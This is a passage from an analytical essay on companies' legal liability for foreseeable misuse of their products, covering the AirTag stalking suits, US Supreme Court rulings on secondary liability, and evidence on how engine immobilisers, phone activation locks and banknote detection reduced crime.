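A company can be negligent without bad intent. The victim must show that the company had a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused the injury. Whether there was a duty depends partly on foreseeability, meaning whether a sensible company would have expected this general kind of harm. A forecast of the misuse is good evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

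Foreseeability also matters when a court considers proximate cause, which requires the carelessness and the injury to be linked closely enough for liability to be fair. Companies often argue that an offender's deliberate act broke this link. In California, that defence works only if both the act and the injury were unforeseeable, as Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) explained in a ruling on Apple's AirTag, *Order Partially Denying and Partially Granting the Motion to Dismiss*. A company that correctly predicted the misuse can therefore lose this defence.

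### Knowing about misuse and helping with it

The US Supreme Court has repeatedly held that a company does not assist misuse merely by knowing about it. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because customers used it to copy television programmes, as Sony knew they would. The court ruled five to four that a company may sell copying equipment if the equipment is capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners recorded programmes to watch later, which the court considered lawful. A ruling against Sony would have given the studios control over a product that many people bought for lawful use.

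*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned an Islamic State gunman who killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American anti-terrorism law, arguing that the companies knew the group recruited on their services and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies because they had treated Islamic State like any other user, their recommendation software worked the same way for all content, and the family had not connected the services to this attack. The justices left open whether a company could be liable for serving a terrorist group in some unusual way or for selling it especially dangerous goods.

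In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers and kept selling through them. The court again ruled unanimously for the companies. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers helped with, and most of the makers sold to distributors, not directly to the suspect dealers. The court treated their failure to police the dealers as indifference, which does not count as assistance. More active involvement, as in the 1943 criminal case *Direct Sales v. United States*, would have been enough. In that case, a mail-order drug company kept selling a country doctor far more morphine than any honest practice could need and encouraged the orders with bulk discounts.

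The latest ruling, *Cox v. Sony*, came on 25 March 2026. This time Sony's music business was among the companies suing over copying. In about two years, they had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices of infringement by its customers, and Cox had disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringing. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court threw out the finding of liability 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. This kind of liability now requires that the company either induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026).

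The decision matters for misuse forecasts because Cox's knowledge was far more specific than Sony's in 1984, since the notices identified individual accounts. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the decision as overturning decades of lower-court decisions that had based liability on knowledge. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent but wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" (Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026)).

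She had a good point about incentives. A 1998 law protects internet providers from copyright claims if they have a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. A provider that can't be held liable anyway has much less reason to earn this protection. But disconnection is a crude safeguard, because one account may serve a whole family or a hospital.

The four decisions rest on different laws, and two concern copyright infringement, which physically hurts nobody. The courts did not decide in any of them whether a company was negligent in designing its product.

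### Statutes that shield companies, and a case that got past one

For guns, Congress has mostly blocked the negligence argument as well. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against makers and dealers over crimes others commit with their products. It has an exception for defective designs, but if someone fired the gun in a criminal act, the statute treats that act as the sole proximate cause, however foreseeable it was. Another exception covers companies that knowingly break laws on the sale or marketing of guns, which is why Mexico had to allege that the makers had aided illegal sales. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that this second exception survived the ruling.

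Online platforms have a different defence under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. In July 2026 Judge Noël Wise dismissed a suit by two people who said Apple had failed to limit the spread of child sexual abuse images on its iCloud storage service. Apple plainly knew about the danger, because it had announced a detection system in 2021 and then abandoned it. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that Wise nonetheless accepted Apple's section 230 defence and found that no law required companies to look for such images. She wrote that it was for legislators "to fix this problem".

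*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) shows how a claim can get past section 230. Snapchat, a messaging app, had a feature that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Many young users believed, wrongly, that the app would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour. Three young men in Wisconsin died in 2017 when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles per hour, shortly after one of them had opened the feature. Two of the families sued, arguing that earlier crashes, news reports and a petition should have alerted the company to the danger. A federal appeals court let the case continue because the claim concerned Snap's own design and didn't depend on the content of any user's message.

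The appeals court denied Snap immunity but did not decide whether it was negligent. The following year, the Georgia Supreme Court considered Snap's duty in a case brought by a motorist hit by a driver who was allegedly using the same feature. It held that a maker's duty to design with reasonable care can cover foreseeable misuse, even when the user breaks the law.

### Who warned about AirTags, and what Apple changed

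Neither legal protection covers location trackers, so they are a better test of how a warning can affect a court case. Apple began selling the AirTag in April 2021 for $29. Nearby Apple devices detect its signal and relay its position to the owner, which makes it useful for finding lost keys and also for following people.

Apple anticipated that AirTags could be used for stalking, and it was the first maker of such trackers to build in alerts against it. Victims allege in lawsuits that domestic violence advocates warned the company before the launch (Top Class Actions, 2026). In documents quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026), Apple acknowledged that it "should have consulted domestic abuse organizations" on its policy before shipping. It also described its safeguards as able to "deter as opposed to prevent" malicious use.

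More warnings followed within weeks. Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post let a colleague track him with an AirTag and got alerts on his iPhone, but the tag itself made no sound for three days and then chirped for only 15 seconds. Privacy advocates Albert Fox Cahn and Eva Galperin wrote in Wired magazine that AirTags were a gift to stalkers. Apple improved the safeguards in stages.

| Date | Safeguard | Who remained poorly protected |
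|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Alerts on iPhones, and a sound once the tag had been away from its owner for three days | Android users, who had to hear the sound |
| June 2021 | The sound began after 8 to 24 hours | Anyone who could not hear a tag hidden in a car |
| December 2021 | An Android app that searched for tags on request | Android users who did not already suspect anything |
| During 2022 | Louder tones, earlier iPhone alerts, directions to a nearby tag, legal warnings for owners | Android users, who still had to start a search themselves |
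| From July 2023 | Automatic alerts about AirTags on Android phones | People followed with other brands |
| May 2024 | A joint Apple and Google standard for alerts on both kinds of phone | People without a smartphone, or followed with a tracker outside the standard |

The gap for Android users lasted more than two years, partly because the best place for an alert was the victim's phone, and Google controlled Android. But in 2021, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt released AirGuard, an Android app that searched for AirTags automatically. Alexander Heinrich and his colleagues described it in a paper the next year. Since a university group managed this from outside, Apple and Google could probably have done it sooner than they did.

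Alerts also depend on people understanding them. In *Can't Keep Them Away* (2023), Kieron Ivy Turk, Alice Hutchings and Alastair Beresford of Cambridge University reported that very few people used anti-stalking features, even among those who knew that someone might be tracking them and had a reason to avoid it. They also noted that these features can't distinguish harmful tracking from innocent tracking, so an alert may mean that a stalker is following someone or that a friend has left keys in the car.

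### Hughes v. Apple

In December 2022 Lauren Hughes and others sued Apple on behalf of stalking victims. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2022) accused the company of spending the rest of 2021 and 2022 "scrambling" to fix its failures. By 2023 the case had 38 plaintiffs. Apple (2023) asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the stalkers had caused the injuries and that no law required the company to protect people from offenders it could not control.

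Chhabria rejected both arguments in March 2024 in the claims of three Californians, though he called it "a close question". He compared the case with *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), in which a driver using Apple's FaceTime video calls crashed into a family's car. The California court in that case agreed that such crashes were foreseeable but found that this alone did not give Apple a duty to prevent them.

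The AirTag case differed from the phone case. Crashes are incidental to a phone's many functions, whereas a tracker's one function is what harms a stalker's victim. A duty to prevent distracted driving might extend to makers of maps, coffee and cosmetics, but a duty on tracker makers would not extend so far. California also allowed drivers some use of phones, but it had no policy in favour of secretly following people. And the tracker's maker had much more control over the danger than the victim did.

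The judge then examined how each alleged weakness had contributed to the harm:

- John Kirkman's estranged wife allegedly found his new home before he received any alert. He then needed several days to find the tag inside his bumper.
- Àine O'Neill's alert arrived only after the tag had revealed her home and workplace. Neither she nor two garages found it, and the police said they couldn't fully help without it. She gave up an acting career in Los Angeles and moved back to Ireland.
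- Roger Derick Hembd heard a faint beeping and found a tag sewn into his son's Batman doll. Chhabria dismissed his claim, with permission to amend it, because the safeguards seemed "(roughly) to have worked".

The surviving claims included strict product liability, under which a maker pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. California has two tests for a defective design. The first asks what ordinary consumers expect, and it suited the case badly because the AirTag was dangerous to people other than its buyers. The judge therefore applied the second, which compares the design's risks with its benefits. Once the victims show that the design caused their injuries, Apple has to prove that the design's benefits justified the risk, given what a safer design would have cost. A trial would therefore produce a comparison of risks, benefits and costs that is missing from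 most arguments about whether a company should have prevented misuse.

No trial has taken place. Chhabria had to assume that the victims' allegations were true, so his ruling does not establish that the AirTag is defective. In March 2026 he refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of three nationwide classes of victims (Mealey's *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag 'Stalking' Victims Suing Apple* (2026)). State laws differed, each stalking incident had its own facts, and the named plaintiffs could not show that anyone was likely to track them with an AirTag again. By early May victims had filed more than 30 separate suits.

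Plaintiffs have continued to file new cases. An Oregon woman says a former boyfriend taped an AirTag under her car, where an inspection revealed it in January (Sellers, *Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims*, 2026). She says she never received a warning (AppleInsider, *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple*, 2026). A suit in October alleged that someone else could turn the alerts off too easily, and sought stronger safeguards.

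### Did the safeguards help Apple in court?

Apple complained in 2023 that its opponents were presenting its efforts to deter misuse as "evidence of liability". There is some truth in this, because designing a safeguard creates documents showing that the company knew about the danger, and each improvement suggests that the earlier version could have been better. The plaintiffs could also judge the AirTag against the promise in press reports that Apple was calling it "stalker proof", although Apple says the phrase came from reporters.

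Overall, however, the safeguards probably reduced Apple's exposure. In Chhabria's analysis, Apple's duty of care came from making and selling a tracker, not from adding safeguards. The safeguards defeated Hembd's claim, at least initially, and are Apple's main defence against the other claims. In American federal courts, a plaintiff may not use later improvements to prove negligence or a defect, but may use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes it. Leaving safeguards out would not have kept Apple out of court, because the same lawyers also sued Tile, a rival that had been slower to add them.

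The cost to Apple still looks small compared with the harm. It reportedly received more than 40,000 stalking reports in the three years to April 2024, and 30 suits would be about one for every 1,300 reports. This ratio is only a rough guide to the share of the harm Apple bears, because some reports may be mistaken, many victims never report anything and the worst cases are the most likely to reach court. Even so, that share is probably far below 10%, the level at which the maker in the earlier worked example would not act whatever the forecast. The refusal to certify a class reduces the share further, because many victims can't afford to sue a large company alone.

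Lawsuits also can't explain most of Apple's improvements. Apple made the 2021 improvements before Hughes sued, and it had already announced the 2022 ones in February of that year. It says its work with Google also began before the suit. Bad publicity is the more obvious cause, though Apple's lawyers may have foreseen the litigation.

Published rulings are poor evidence on that last possibility because they leave out most settlements and the design changes that companies make to avoid being sued. In 2022 the insurers of the gun maker Remington agreed to pay $73 million to families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School, after Connecticut's highest court had allowed a claim about the company's marketing. No court decided whether Remington was liable. Snap withdrew its speed feature in June 2021, about six weeks after losing the appeal in *Lemmon*. The company said that few people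 still used the feature, but the timing suggests that the prospect of a trial mattered.

### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Both buyers and bystanders can claim. They must show that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, though courts may presume some of this when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain. They do not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

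When judging this, courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". According to the directive's introductory text, this can include misuse, but only if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a worker's lapse of concentration. A stalker's conduct is foreseeable but hardly reasonable, so courts will have to settle whether a victim could succeed by arguing that a tracker was too easy to abuse.

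The directive is clearer about offenders who exploit a defect. A company's liability to the victim isn't reduced because someone else's act contributed to the damage, such as a criminal using a security flaw to break into a device. But the victim must still establish the defect, so this rule doesn't make a maker liable for crimes committed with a product that has none.

Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A maker can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control, which could matter for retrofits. But a product isn't defective merely because a better version or an update appears later.

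The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some loss of property and data. A stalking victim in severe distress might therefore not qualify without a diagnosis, such as an anxiety disorder. In California, Chhabria let claims for emotional distress go ahead without requiring a diagnosis.

### How wide should liability be?

One argument for narrow liability is that lawful users would otherwise pay higher prices or lose useful products because of other people's crimes. Noel Francisco, who argued for Smith & Wesson, told the ABA Journal that millions of Americans buy and use the company's legal product. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Clarifies Limits of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2025) likewise objects to treating routine sales as complicity. Uncertain liability may also deter new firms more than established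 ones, which can afford lawyers. Another argument is that the offender deserves the blame. Some MacRumors readers asked whether victims would next sue the makers of kitchen knives, or of the car the stalker drove.

Supporters of wider liability answer that blaming the offender often leaves the victim uncompensated. O'Neill, for example, never learned who was following her. The maker profits from every sale, including sales to stalkers, and knows far more than the victims about what a safeguard would cost. Chhabria observed that tracker makers are in the best position to promote the safe use of their products.

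The comparison with knives is imperfect because Apple could make its tags louder and its alerts faster, whereas nobody knows how to make a kitchen knife that cuts only food. Liability is easiest to justify when a product causes harm through its main function and the maker could cheaply reduce the danger without making the product much less useful to lawful users. It is hardest to justify when the only safeguard is to cut customers off from something as general as an internet connection. This distinction supports keeping aiding-and-abetting liability narrow while allowing negligence claims over particular design choices.

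Juries judge a design with hindsight. A company that can't predict what they will consider reasonable may remove useful features or settle weak claims. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by setting minimum safeguards in advance and giving makers that meet them some protection in court. They would need to update those minimums regularly, since the industry's best safeguards in April 2021 looked inadequate within weeks.

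## Products whose theft or misuse was reduced by design

To reduce car theft, the European Union has required every new passenger car sold there since October 1998 to have an electronic engine immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting unless it detects the right key. Phone makers later added activation locks, which stop anyone without the owner's password from using a stolen phone. Makers of copiers and image software agreed to block the copying of banknotes. Of these safeguards, only banknote detection restricts the product's own user rather than a thief, and a safeguard against hostile drone pilots would have to do the same.

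A fall in crime after a safeguard arrives is weak evidence that the safeguard worked, because crime may have been falling anyway or police may have changed their tactics. Comparing products that gained the safeguard with similar products that did not, over the same years, gives better evidence, but it can still mislead if thieves switch targets, which criminologists call displacement. Suppose thieves steal 100 cars of each of two models a year, one model gains a safeguard, and they then steal 60 of that model and 140 of the other. The protected model now has 57% fewer thefts than the unprotected one, but the total is still 200. A good study therefore has to measure displacement.

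### Engine immobilisers in Europe

The best study of this kind is *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013). It uses records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 to calculate yearly theft rates for 24 common models, separately for cars of each age. Manufacturers made immobilisers standard on different models in different years between 1995 and 1998, so the study could separate the immobiliser's effect from the effects of a car's age, its model and the general trend in crime. Alarms and central locking spread gradually, so they can't easily explain a sudden drop in thefts when a model gained an immobiliser.

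The study reports that the immobiliser reduced a car's risk of theft by 72%. Thefts of older cars without one rose by 26%, which the economists attribute to displacement, leaving a net reduction of 46%. The 72% and 46% are somewhat too high because the economists read coefficients from a logarithmic model directly as percentages. Converted exactly, the reductions are about 51% and 37%. The raw averages support the 51% figure, since each year thieves stole 1.87 of every 1,000 cars with a standard immobiliser and 3.89 of every 1,000 without.

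The displacement estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that some thefts shifted to the cars of people who could not afford newer ones. The net figure best describes a country where every car has the device. The benefit was smaller while many older cars remained on the road.

The safeguard still cost much less than the thefts it prevented. It added at most 50 euros to the cost of a car. With an annual theft risk of 0.5% and a car's life of 14.5 years, van Ours and Vollaard calculate a cost of about 1,500 euros for each theft prevented. The corrected effect raises this to about 1,900 euros, while the estimates they cite of a theft's cost to society range from 5,000 to 12,000 euros.

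The device worked best on cheap cars, which joyriders and other casual thieves tend to choose. Its estimated effect on executive cars was too small to distinguish from zero. Professional thieves found ways to disable it about ten years after its introduction, which fits the arms race that Ekblom and Pease describe.

The only drawback for drivers was a small extra cost, and car owners benefited most from the protection. Yet few people bought it separately. In a 2005 survey, almost 90% of Dutch car owners had no security device beyond those that came with the car. Theft is rare enough that most people ignore it until it happens to them, so even a safeguard that benefits the buyer may have to be required by law.

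### The same makers in Canada and the United States

In 2002 Canada tried to negotiate a voluntary agreement on immobilisers, but this failed because some manufacturers were reluctant, according to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Motor Vehicle Safety Regulations (Theft Protection)* (2025). The government then made immobilisers compulsory for most new cars and light trucks from September 2007. About 80% of new vehicles already had one when it announced the rule (Government of Canada, 2005), so the law mainly affected the companies that had held back.

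The United States had no such rule, but most manufacturers fitted immobilisers anyway. The devices were standard on 96% of other makers' 2015 model lines but only 26% of Hyundai's and Kia's, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), a Highway Loss Data Institute analysis of American insurance claims. When American thefts surged, the two companies told CTV News that their Canadian cars did not have the same problem because of Canada's regulations, so they knew how to fit the device.

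Despite the omission, theft claims for Hyundais and Kias were close to the American average until 2020. Then thieves worked out how easy the cars were to steal, and young people calling themselves the Kia Boys spread the method through online videos. At the peak in mid-2023, owners of the most vulnerable cars made more than 37 theft claims a year per 1,000 insured cars, while the average for all makes stayed below three.

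The videos were only part of the cause. *Multi-Scale Spatio-Temporal Exploratory Analysis of Urban Vehicle Theft* (2026), a study of Los Angeles police records, finds that the rise in Hyundai and Kia thefts there began in 2020, before the trend became widely known. The two makes went from about 3% of the city's car thefts in 2015–2019 to about 21% in 2022. Thefts also rose faster in some places than in others. The Highway Loss Data Institute (2021) estimated that in Wisconsin, theft claims and losses for the two makes were already more than 30 times higher in 2021 than in 2019.

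Marginal Revolution's *What the Kia-Hyundai Crime Wave Tells Us About the Long-Term Decline* (2023) argues that the surge in thefts counts against theories that explain crime by the number of criminals. Americans had not suddenly become less honest, and if they had, the thefts would not have been concentrated in two makes of car. The argument is persuasive about why thieves chose these cars but less so about the timing, because the cars were just as vulnerable in 2015. An opportunity has little effect until offenders learn of it. A product can therefore go unprotected for a decade without trouble, which its maker can mistake for evidence that the safeguard is unnecessary.

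The thefts also harmed people who did not own the cars. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025), thefts of Hyundais and Kias in Minneapolis and Saint Paul rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022. The authorities linked the 2022 thefts in Minneapolis to five homicides, 36 robberies and 265 vehicle accidents.

The two countries' total theft figures are much less useful for judging immobilisers. The CVMA (2025), which represents car manufacturers in Canada, says Canadian thefts grew faster than American ones after 2021 despite Canada's stricter rule. It attributes the later fall to better enforcement at the border and elsewhere. Manufacturers have an interest in this explanation, but the type of crime did change. Stobbe, in *How to actually cut down on auto thefts*, contrasts the teenagers who once committed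 most car thefts in Regina with today's thieves, who usually ship cars to Africa and the Middle East. Immobilisers were much more effective against the teenagers.

Canada's rule also became outdated: when the government proposed an update in December 2025, it still referred to a technical standard from 1998, when thieves relied on simple hand tools. The update would cost about 45 companies a total of 0.8 million Canadian dollars over ten years, mostly for paperwork. Industry groups told officials that revisions to these standards had been largely administrative. Updating a legal minimum is cheap in such a case, but it does little if the new version requires only what manufacturers already do.

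### Retrofitting the cars already on the road

Hyundai and Kia began offering a free anti-theft software update in February 2023. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared cars that received it with eligible cars that had not, allowing for differences in model, state, driver and the number of registered vehicles per square mile. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke into them but could not drive them away.

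Owners chose whether to bring their cars in for the update, so careful people may be overrepresented among those who did. IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier analysis that put the reduction at more than half. The estimate later fell, partly because thieves were also losing interest in cars without the update.

By December 2024 only about 40% of eligible Hyundais and Kias had received the update. If it prevented 46% of claims on those cars, it would directly have reduced claims across all eligible cars by about 18%, but claims had fallen by about 70% from their peak. Some thieves may have given up on both makes because they could not tell which cars were protected, and the window sticker that came with the update may also have deterred them. Stealing these cars may simply have gone out of fashion, which could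 explain much of the fall. American thefts of all makes also fell by 16.6% in 2024, and Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia’s Anti-Theft Measures Fuel Steep Dip in US Vehicle Thefts* (2025) quotes a Cornell professor who pointed to better supplies of parts and new cars. Thefts of all makes fell by a further 23% in 2025, according to F&I and Showroom's *Fewer Cars Disappeared Last Year* (2026).

In December 2025, 35 attorneys general announced a settlement that requires Hyundai and Kia to offer a free metal guard for the ignition and to fit immobilisers to all future American cars. The states had alleged that thieves often got round the software. The companies estimated that the guards could cost more than $500 million, which would be roughly $60 for each of the eight million or so eligible cars. A factory immobiliser costs about the same in Europe, so the companies may spend as much on a weaker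 safeguard, after years of thefts, as they would have spent on the better one. Hyundais and Kias still made up 22% of the cars stolen in Saint Paul in 2025, compared with 3.8% in 2020. Ekblom predicts this kind of long "legacy" of crime when makers add security late.

Winnipeg, in Canada, tried voluntary and then compulsory immobiliser retrofits. It had the highest rate of car theft in North America from 2003 to 2007, and the thieves were mostly teenagers stealing for excitement. The public insurer, which bore much of the cost of the thefts, gave free immobilisers to owners of the most vulnerable vehicles. This protected 63,000 vehicles but had little effect, because a thief who found a protected van could walk down the block to an identical one without the device. From September 2007 the province refused to register the most vulnerable models unless they had an immobiliser. Thieves then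 moved to other models, and officials drew up a second list of models.

The Manitoba Auto Theft Task Force's *The Winnipeg Auto Theft Suppression Strategy* (2009) reports that by April 2009 the theft rate was 76% below its 2004 level. But the same programme placed the most active offenders under close supervision and added police to catch those who broke their curfews. Thefts fell by 29% in 2007, when the compulsory immobiliser rule was in force for only the last four months, so supervision and policing must have contributed. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much. Fitting an immobiliser to an existing vehicle cost about 400 Canadian dollars, several times the European factory price.

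### Activation locks on phones

By 2012 thefts of iPhones and iPads made up 14% of all crime in New York City, according to a New York Times figure that Phone Scoop (2013) repeats. The next year Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, and George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, started a campaign called Secure Our Smartphones to make the industry disable stolen phones. Police chiefs joined, as did Boris Johnson, then London's mayor (Mayor of London, *Boris Johnson Joins International “Secure Our Smartphones” Initiative*, 2013). Theft victims are normally scattered and unorganised, but in this case elected officials acted as the political entrepreneurs that Wilson's theory requires.

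Phone makers were more willing to add anti-theft software than the carriers that sold their phones. Collins's *Carriers reject kill switch for stolen smartphones* (2013) reports that Samsung proposed installing it as standard and five American carriers refused. The industry objected that hackers could use a "kill switch" to disable people's phones. Gascón, who had read emails between Samsung and a software developer, accused the carriers of protecting their income from phone insurance. TechRadar's *US carriers reportedly rejected anti-theft 'kill switch' in Samsung phones* notes that the carriers' trade group did not address the accusation. The hacking risk was real, but makers could reduce it by tying the lock to the owner's account, and the carriers had a financial reason to exaggerate it.

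Apple could change its own software without the carriers' permission, and it introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, before any law required one. In 2014 Congress and several state legislatures considered bills to require such locks. *Varied “Kill Switch” Legislation Could Balkanize National Mobile Device Markets*, a law firm's commentary, warned of conflicting state rules and potential fines of up to $3,000 per violation in New York. The wireless industry's trade group announced a voluntary commitment that April, Minnesota passed the first law in May, and California followed in August. Google and Microsoft promised locks in their next phone systems only after Minnesota acted, as a reader quoted by Elmer-DeWitt (2014) pointed out. No company wanted to build a separate phone for each state, so two legislatures could in effect set a national standard.

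Apple's head start over Samsung, which added its own lock in April 2014, made it possible to compare the two. The campaign published these figures, which Claims Journal (2014) reported:

| City | Period | Apple products | Samsung phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | First five months of 2014, compared with a year earlier | Robberies down 19%, grand larcenies down 29% | Robberies and grand larcenies up more than 40% |
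| San Francisco | Six months after Apple's lock, compared with the six months before | Robberies down 38% | Robberies up 12% |
| London | Same as San Francisco | Thefts down 24% | Thefts up 3% |

The pattern's appearance in three cities is encouraging, but these are simple percentages from campaigners who wanted the policy to succeed. They aren't adjusted for changes in how many people owned each brand or, in San Francisco and London, for the time of year. Some thieves probably switched to Samsung phones, which makes the contrast between the brands look too large. But Elmer-DeWitt noted that San Francisco's thieves still overwhelmingly preferred Apple. If they had been stealing five iPhones for every Samsung, a 12% rise in Samsung robberies would have offset only about 6% of the fall in iPhone robberies.

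WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015) reported that phone robberies in New York had also fallen since Apple's change, by 16% overall and 25% for iPhones. Because the total fell, thieves switching to other phones cannot have offset the whole drop in iPhone robberies. But robberies of all kinds fell by about 14% in New York in 2014, and because robbers so often took phones, it is hard to tell whether the drop in phone robberies caused the overall drop or resulted from it. The lock probably reduced iPhone theft for a time, but no estimate of its effect is as reliable as the Dutch one for immobilisers.

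The improvement did not last everywhere. Recorded phone thefts in London rose from about 29,000 in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, to more than 80,000 in 2024. Organised gangs send many of the phones abroad, where a locked phone still has some value, if only for its parts. Locks have also been a minor inconvenience for lawful users, because someone who buys a used phone can't activate it if the previous owner forgot to sign out.

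### Banknotes and colour copiers

In the early 1990s, colour copiers became good enough to make passable counterfeit money. The immediate victim is usually a shopkeeper or customer who accepts a fake note and cannot exchange it for a real one. But widespread counterfeiting also threatens confidence in the currency, so the state had its own strong motive to prevent it. Copier makers began adding features that detected banknotes and blocked copying.

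Scanners, home printers and image software soon made copiers only part of the problem. A group of central banks, formed at the request of the governors of the Group of Ten leading economies, commissioned and paid for a detection system that makers could build into many kinds of product. The American company Digimarc did much of the development, and the central banks supplied the finished software to makers. In March 2004 the group, which then included 27 central banks, announced that several leading hardware and software companies had voluntarily adopted the system.

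In January 2004, after customers had already found out, Adobe admitted that Photoshop now blocked images of some banknotes, and said it had kept quiet at the bankers' request. Artists complained that a private company was policing their work, and asked what else it might block later. Some had a lawful need for such images, since many countries allow pictures of banknotes in advertising or teaching, subject to rules on size and appearance. The restriction affected very few of Adobe's customers, though, and the secrecy probably damaged trust more than the restriction did. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that some colour laser printers also added a hidden code to every page that could identify the machine. That safeguard affected the privacy of everyone who used those printers.

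Makers agreed partly because the safeguard cost them little and hardly anyone buys a printer to copy money. No maker wanted to be known as the brand counterfeiters preferred. States could also legislate, and the European Central Bank was then considering whether European law should make detection compulsory. Makers took part voluntarily, but refusing a central bank was much riskier for them than ignoring a stalking victim.

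How much counterfeiting the system has prevented is uncertain. The central banks do not appear to have published an evaluation, understandably, since details of its failures would help counterfeiters. According to the US Secret Service, the share of counterfeit dollars made with digital equipment rose from less than 1% in 1995 to nearly 60% in 2013. This rise does not show that the system failed, because good printers spread to millions of homes in those years, and there might have been far more counterfeits without detection.

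Central banks withdrew about 554,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2024, or 18 for every million genuine notes in circulation. This low rate does not prove that detection worked, because holograms, special paper, police work and the decline of cash must all have contributed to it. To measure the effect of detection, researchers would need to compare similar places or products with and without it, which is difficult because makers sold the same products almost everywhere. The banknote case is therefore good evidence about how to get makers to agree to a safeguard, but it is little help in judging how much the safeguard achieves.

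### Buyers, bystanders and central banks

Immobilisers and activation locks only have to identify the rightful owner, which they do by checking for the right key or password. They do not have to determine what the user intends. This check cannot stop owners from misusing their own products. For example, a stalker has the correct password for his own tracker. The product must then detect the misuse itself, which is easy only if misuse looks different from lawful use.

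| Safeguard | Main victim | Who had to agree | What the machine can recognise | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine immobiliser | The car's owner | Dozens of car makers, until a law settled it | A missing key | About 50 euros |
| Activation lock | The phone's owner | A few phone and software companies; carriers could delay it | A missing password | Some used phones become unusable |
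| Banknote detection | People who accept counterfeits, and the state | A few copier makers, then many printer and software companies | The banknote | Small for most people |
| Drone geofencing | People and sites below | Mainly one dominant maker | A restricted location, but not the pilot's intent | Delays for approved flights |
| Tracker alerts | The person followed | Apple and Google, then other tracker makers | A tag travelling with a stranger, which may be innocent | False alarms, and less help in tracing stolen goods |
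| Police access to encrypted messages | Victims of crimes planned in private | Every popular messaging service | Nothing that separates a criminal's encrypted message from anyone else's | Weaker security for everyone |

The number of firms seems to matter less than whether the victims are customers. Drones had one dominant maker with a working safeguard, which should have made agreement easy, while car makers were numerous and still ended up with the same device. Theft victims are customers who can choose another brand, and their insurers can charge more for a vulnerable product or refuse to cover it, as two large American insurers did with some older Hyundais and Kias. Owners can also sue together. Hyundai and Kia agreed in 2023 to a settlement with owners worth about $200 million, whereas the AirTag stalking victims could not get a court to treat them as a class.

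However, buyers don't always get the protection they want. They can't see an immobiliser in a showroom, and most buyers of cheap Hyundais and Kias sold in America probably never knew their cars lacked one. Customers press makers for protection only when they know about a danger, usually after it has hurt some of them. But this pressure does come, and it gives makers a commercial reason to cooperate with legislators.

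The banknote case shows that third-party victims can get a safeguard too, since the people it protected were mostly not the copier makers' customers. These people had the backing of central banks, which were victims themselves, would pay for the technology and could credibly threaten a law. The central banks also designed the banknotes, so they could make them easier for machines to recognise. Prisons and stalking victims can't redesign the drones or trackers used against them.

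Governments could have given people exposed to drones some of the same bargaining power. Airports and prisons have fixed, published locations, so software can detect a flight towards them much more easily than it can detect a criminal message. But no American agency required DJI to keep its geofencing, or paid the company to let lawful users unlock it faster.

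## How often misuse forecasts come true

The Dutch researchers could estimate how many car thefts immobilisers prevented because thieves were still stealing cars without them. Misuse forecasts rarely come with such a comparison. People recognise a forecast as correct when the predicted harm happens, so every forecast they recognise as correct describes a harm that nobody prevented. The histories of drones, encrypted phones and AirTags all start from forecasts of this kind. Studying only the forecasts that came true selects on the outcome and hides both false alarms and successful prevention.

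### What observers miss

Suppose experts issue 100 warnings. Thirty describe harms that would occur if nobody acted, and the other 70 are false alarms. Governments and companies act on 10 of the 30 and prevent 8 of those 10 harms.

| Kind of warning | Number | What observers see |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and nobody acted | 20 | Harm |
| Real, and the action failed | 2 | Harm |
| Real, and the action worked | 8 | No harm |
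| False alarm | 70 | No harm |

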